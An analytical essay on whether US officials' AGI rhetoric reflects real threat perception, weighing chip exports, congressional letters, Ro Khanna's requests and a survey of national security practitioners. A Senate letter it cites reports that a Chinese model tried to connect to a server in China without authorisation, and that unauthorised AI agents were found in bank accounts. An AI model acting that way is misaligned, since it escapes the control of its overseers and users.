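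Chip exports, however, are evidence against a change in threat perception. When Trump signed the accord, he said, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place. Yet his administration had approved sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be strange if officials believed that a single race would settle everything.

When Senator Elissa Slotkin raised this in May, Michael argued that selling chips two versions behind the best could keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and slow the growth of China's own industry. He also admitted that industry opinion was divided. An official could therefore believe in the race and still support the sales, so the sales only slightly lower the probability that officials are really alarmed.

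Votes are often harder to interpret than any of this. In June Congress let a surveillance power, Section 702, lapse. The Bulwark describes it as the most productive tool for collecting foreign intelligence. Soon afterwards the United States and its four partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that AI models would be capable of large-scale cyberattacks within months. But the lapse shows little about what members thought of AI, because Trump had tied the renewal to an unrelated bill on voter identification.

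### What officials ask the agencies

By the spring of 2026, the intelligence agencies had given AI a much more prominent place in their annual threat assessment, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* recounts that the agencies named China as the most capable competitor and said Beijing aimed to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030. They also pointed to the use of AI for targeting in recent wars. This is good evidence that the agencies saw AI as a bigger threat, but the 2030 date refers to Chinese leadership in AI and is not a forecast of AGI.

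Many requests from Congress also concern present dangers. The Straits Times reported that on 14 September Chuck Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on the testing of frontier models, Chinese access to chips and AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure. Senators would learn more from a classified briefing than from an open hearing. But Schumer made the demand in public and accused the Trump administration of "looking the other way", so the demand also served his party.

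A letter to Clayton that the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) posted, dated 17 November, fits the incident explanation almost perfectly. Its authors use "Super Intelligence" only in the name of Clayton's task force and write "AI" everywhere else. They give four reasons for urgency:

- AI had found serious flaws in PHP, software that millions of websites use
- banks had found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts
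- companies in Japan had suffered large data breaches
- researchers had reported that a Chinese model tried to connect to a server in China without authorisation

They also want measures specific to these problems, such as standards for defensive AI tools and faster software repair, and none of their reasons depends on AGI.

Ro Khanna has come much closer to what the first explanation predicts. In late September he, by then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, asked Clayton for two formal assessments, one of America's ability to respond if someone lost control of an advanced AI system and one of how well Xi and the Chinese Communist Party understood catastrophic risks, including misaligned AI. He also asked three Chinese companies for their plans and timelines for AGI and superintelligence, according to IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks*.

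The question about Xi is especially revealing because the answer could hurt Khanna's case for a treaty with China. An assessment that Beijing didn't care about these risks would make a treaty look hopeless. A politician who only wanted support for his treaty might have avoided the question.

Khanna's statements have also stayed fairly consistent. At a shadow hearing that the committee's Democrats held in early December without the Republican majority, he repeated his call for global pauses on AGI and on recursive self-improvement. He defined AGI as "AI that exceeds human capabilities". Khanna represents Silicon Valley, so he could lose support by calling to pause and tax its main product.

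But some evidence also supports the other explanations. VirasoroVirtual's *Ro Khanna pide un tratado entre EE.UU. y China* (2026) describes Khanna as a possible presidential candidate, and after September many voters feared AI. One of his three witnesses in December was Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence. EdexLive's *US lawmaker Ro Khanna urges global pause on AGI and self-improving AI* reports that the first step Khanna proposed for quick action was to "save the Internet", after weeks of repeated website outages.

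The request took little effort. Khanna was in the minority and could not compel Clayton to answer, and the letters reached the press at once. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. If Khanna then uses staff time, subpoenas or bargaining power to get the two assessments, that will be much better evidence of a change in threat perception than the letter was.

### Surveys and interviews

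The most direct way to find out what officials believe is to ask them in confidence. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, did so with 111 national security practitioners, 87% of whom had served or were still serving in the US government. Respondents gave the years by which they thought AGI-like systems had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving:

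- 63% expected AGI-like systems by 2032, and 80% by 2035
- they expected superintelligence roughly five years after AGI
- the median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%

*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a median forecast that AGI was 90% likely by 2040. Such forecasts are much more specific than any beliefs that could be extracted from speeches. Respondents also have nothing to gain politically from their answers on an anonymous form, unlike when they give a speech.

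The sample is the main weakness. The institute invited 350 people through its professional networks and other participants' suggestions, and paid each respondent $150. More than 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, funded the survey as a partner. People who find AGI interesting were probably more likely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it.

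Nonresponse could change this result considerably. If 63% of the 111 respondents expected AGI by 2032, that is about 70 people. If, for example, only 30% of the other 239 invitees would have agreed, that adds about 72 people, and the share among everyone invited would be 142 of 350, or 41%. A larger sample of the same kind of people would have the same bias, although the foreword claims that the sample size was designed to avoid bias in either direction. The researchers themselves warn that the sample may overrepresent people who see AI as an important issue.

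They also note that respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and take this as a sign that different groups have noticed the same leap in capability. But people who work on AI policy read forecasts, so some respondents may have repeated a date they had seen, much as a speaker may repeat words supplied by someone else. Asking respondents where they got their dates would help show whether this happened.

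*Safety Takes a Back Seat* summarizes a good survey misleadingly when it says that 33% of respondents expect AI to escape human control within ten years. In the full survey, 33% is the median probability that respondents gave for that outcome. If everyone had answered 33%, nobody would have thought the loss of control more likely than not.

This survey closed on 15 July 2026, the day before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, which makes it a useful baseline. A single survey cannot show that anyone's perception changed, but the institute could ask the same people the same questions again. If their median date moved from 2032 to 2030, selection bias would be a poor explanation, because it would affect both rounds in much the same way. The analyst could also repeat the scoring in *What Washington Says About AGI*, from January 2026, and compare the change in private beliefs with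 the change in public statements.

Other surveys reach more officials but have reported on different questions. Penta Group surveyed 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff, and 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 (Axios, *AI use surges among policymakers*, 2026). Some AGI phrases may therefore reach officials from a chatbot. CNCT Capitol Pulse found that 57% of congressional aides favoured a combination of federal and state AI rules (Institute for Family Studies, *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid*, 2026). Aides are 27 on average, so they may think quite differently about AI from the members they work for.

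An interviewer can find out why an official changed her mind, which a survey usually can't show. The interviewer should begin with decisions and dates, such as when the official first asked for a briefing on AGI and what she did afterwards, and only then ask what she believed. People tend to remember their past views as closer to their present ones than they were. After September 2026 many officials will sincerely recall having worried all along, so the interviewer should check each answer against a calendar, an email or a colleague's account. Officials also have reputations to protect, and those who agree to talk are likely to be the ones proud of their record.

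Even in a confidential survey, some officials may hide an opinion such as "AGI is mostly hype". A list experiment can estimate how many respondents hold that opinion without requiring anyone to admit it. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "AGI is mostly hype". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% agree with the extra statement. The method needs large samples. With 100 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error would be nearly 30 percentage points, making the result almost useless. With 1,000 in each half, the margin would be about nine points.

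### When borrowed words bind

Political scientists who study rhetoric have a strong objection to this approach, which assumes that words matter only if the speaker believes them. A claim can constrain even officials who never believed it. Once an official has used a claim to justify one policy, opponents can use it to demand another. She then has to comply, withdraw the claim, or look like a hypocrite.

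Representative Hale, the invented lawmaker, wanted a chip factory, so she read out a staff statement that AGI would arrive by 2029. At the next budget meeting, a colleague quotes the statement and asks why she has proposed nothing for testing such systems. Her local newspaper reports the question, and she responds by moving $20 million from the factory to a testing programme, although her estimate of the danger hasn't changed.

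Trump's critics are trying something like this with chips. In November, three House Democrats wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about exports to China. "You cannot claim to be protecting American leadership in artificial intelligence", they wrote, while letting a strategic competitor have the country's most advanced technology (The Tribune's *Democrats demand answers on Trump's AI policy amid alleged Chinese spy plot*). Their argument depended only on Lutnick having claimed to be winning the AI race, whether or not he believed in it.

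Such pressure often fails. When Slotkin made a similar argument in May, Michael replied that the sales would help America stay ahead. He kept the claim but denied that it had the consequence she wanted. Rhetoric constrains a speaker most when the claim is specific, an audience that matters to her remembers it, and she can't easily reinterpret it. A promise to submit every new model to an outside auditor is much harder to escape than a vague claim like "We must win," so the accord may eventually constrain the companies more than its legal status suggests.

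AGI language can also create obligations when it is written into a law or used to set up an office. Section 1535 requires a Pentagon committee to study AGI, whether or not the legislators who wrote the section were worried about it. The committee's findings could then change the views of people who had used the term only for convenience.

Even if a speaker doesn't believe her own rhetoric, it causes an action when she wouldn't have taken that action without it. To distinguish this from a change in belief, an analyst would look for signs that critics quoted her earlier claim shortly before she acted, that she resisted the action in private, and that she did just enough to satisfy them. Someone who had come to fear AGI would be more likely to act before anyone challenged her, and to continue once the critics had moved on.

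The objection also weakens actions that take effort as evidence of belief. In the illustration, the senator's request for an intelligence estimate had a ratio of 3, because only 10% of senators with unchanged views would make one. If critics can shame such senators into asking, that figure might be 20%. The ratio would then drop to 1.5 and the final probability to 22%, even though the agencies would do the same amount of work on the request.
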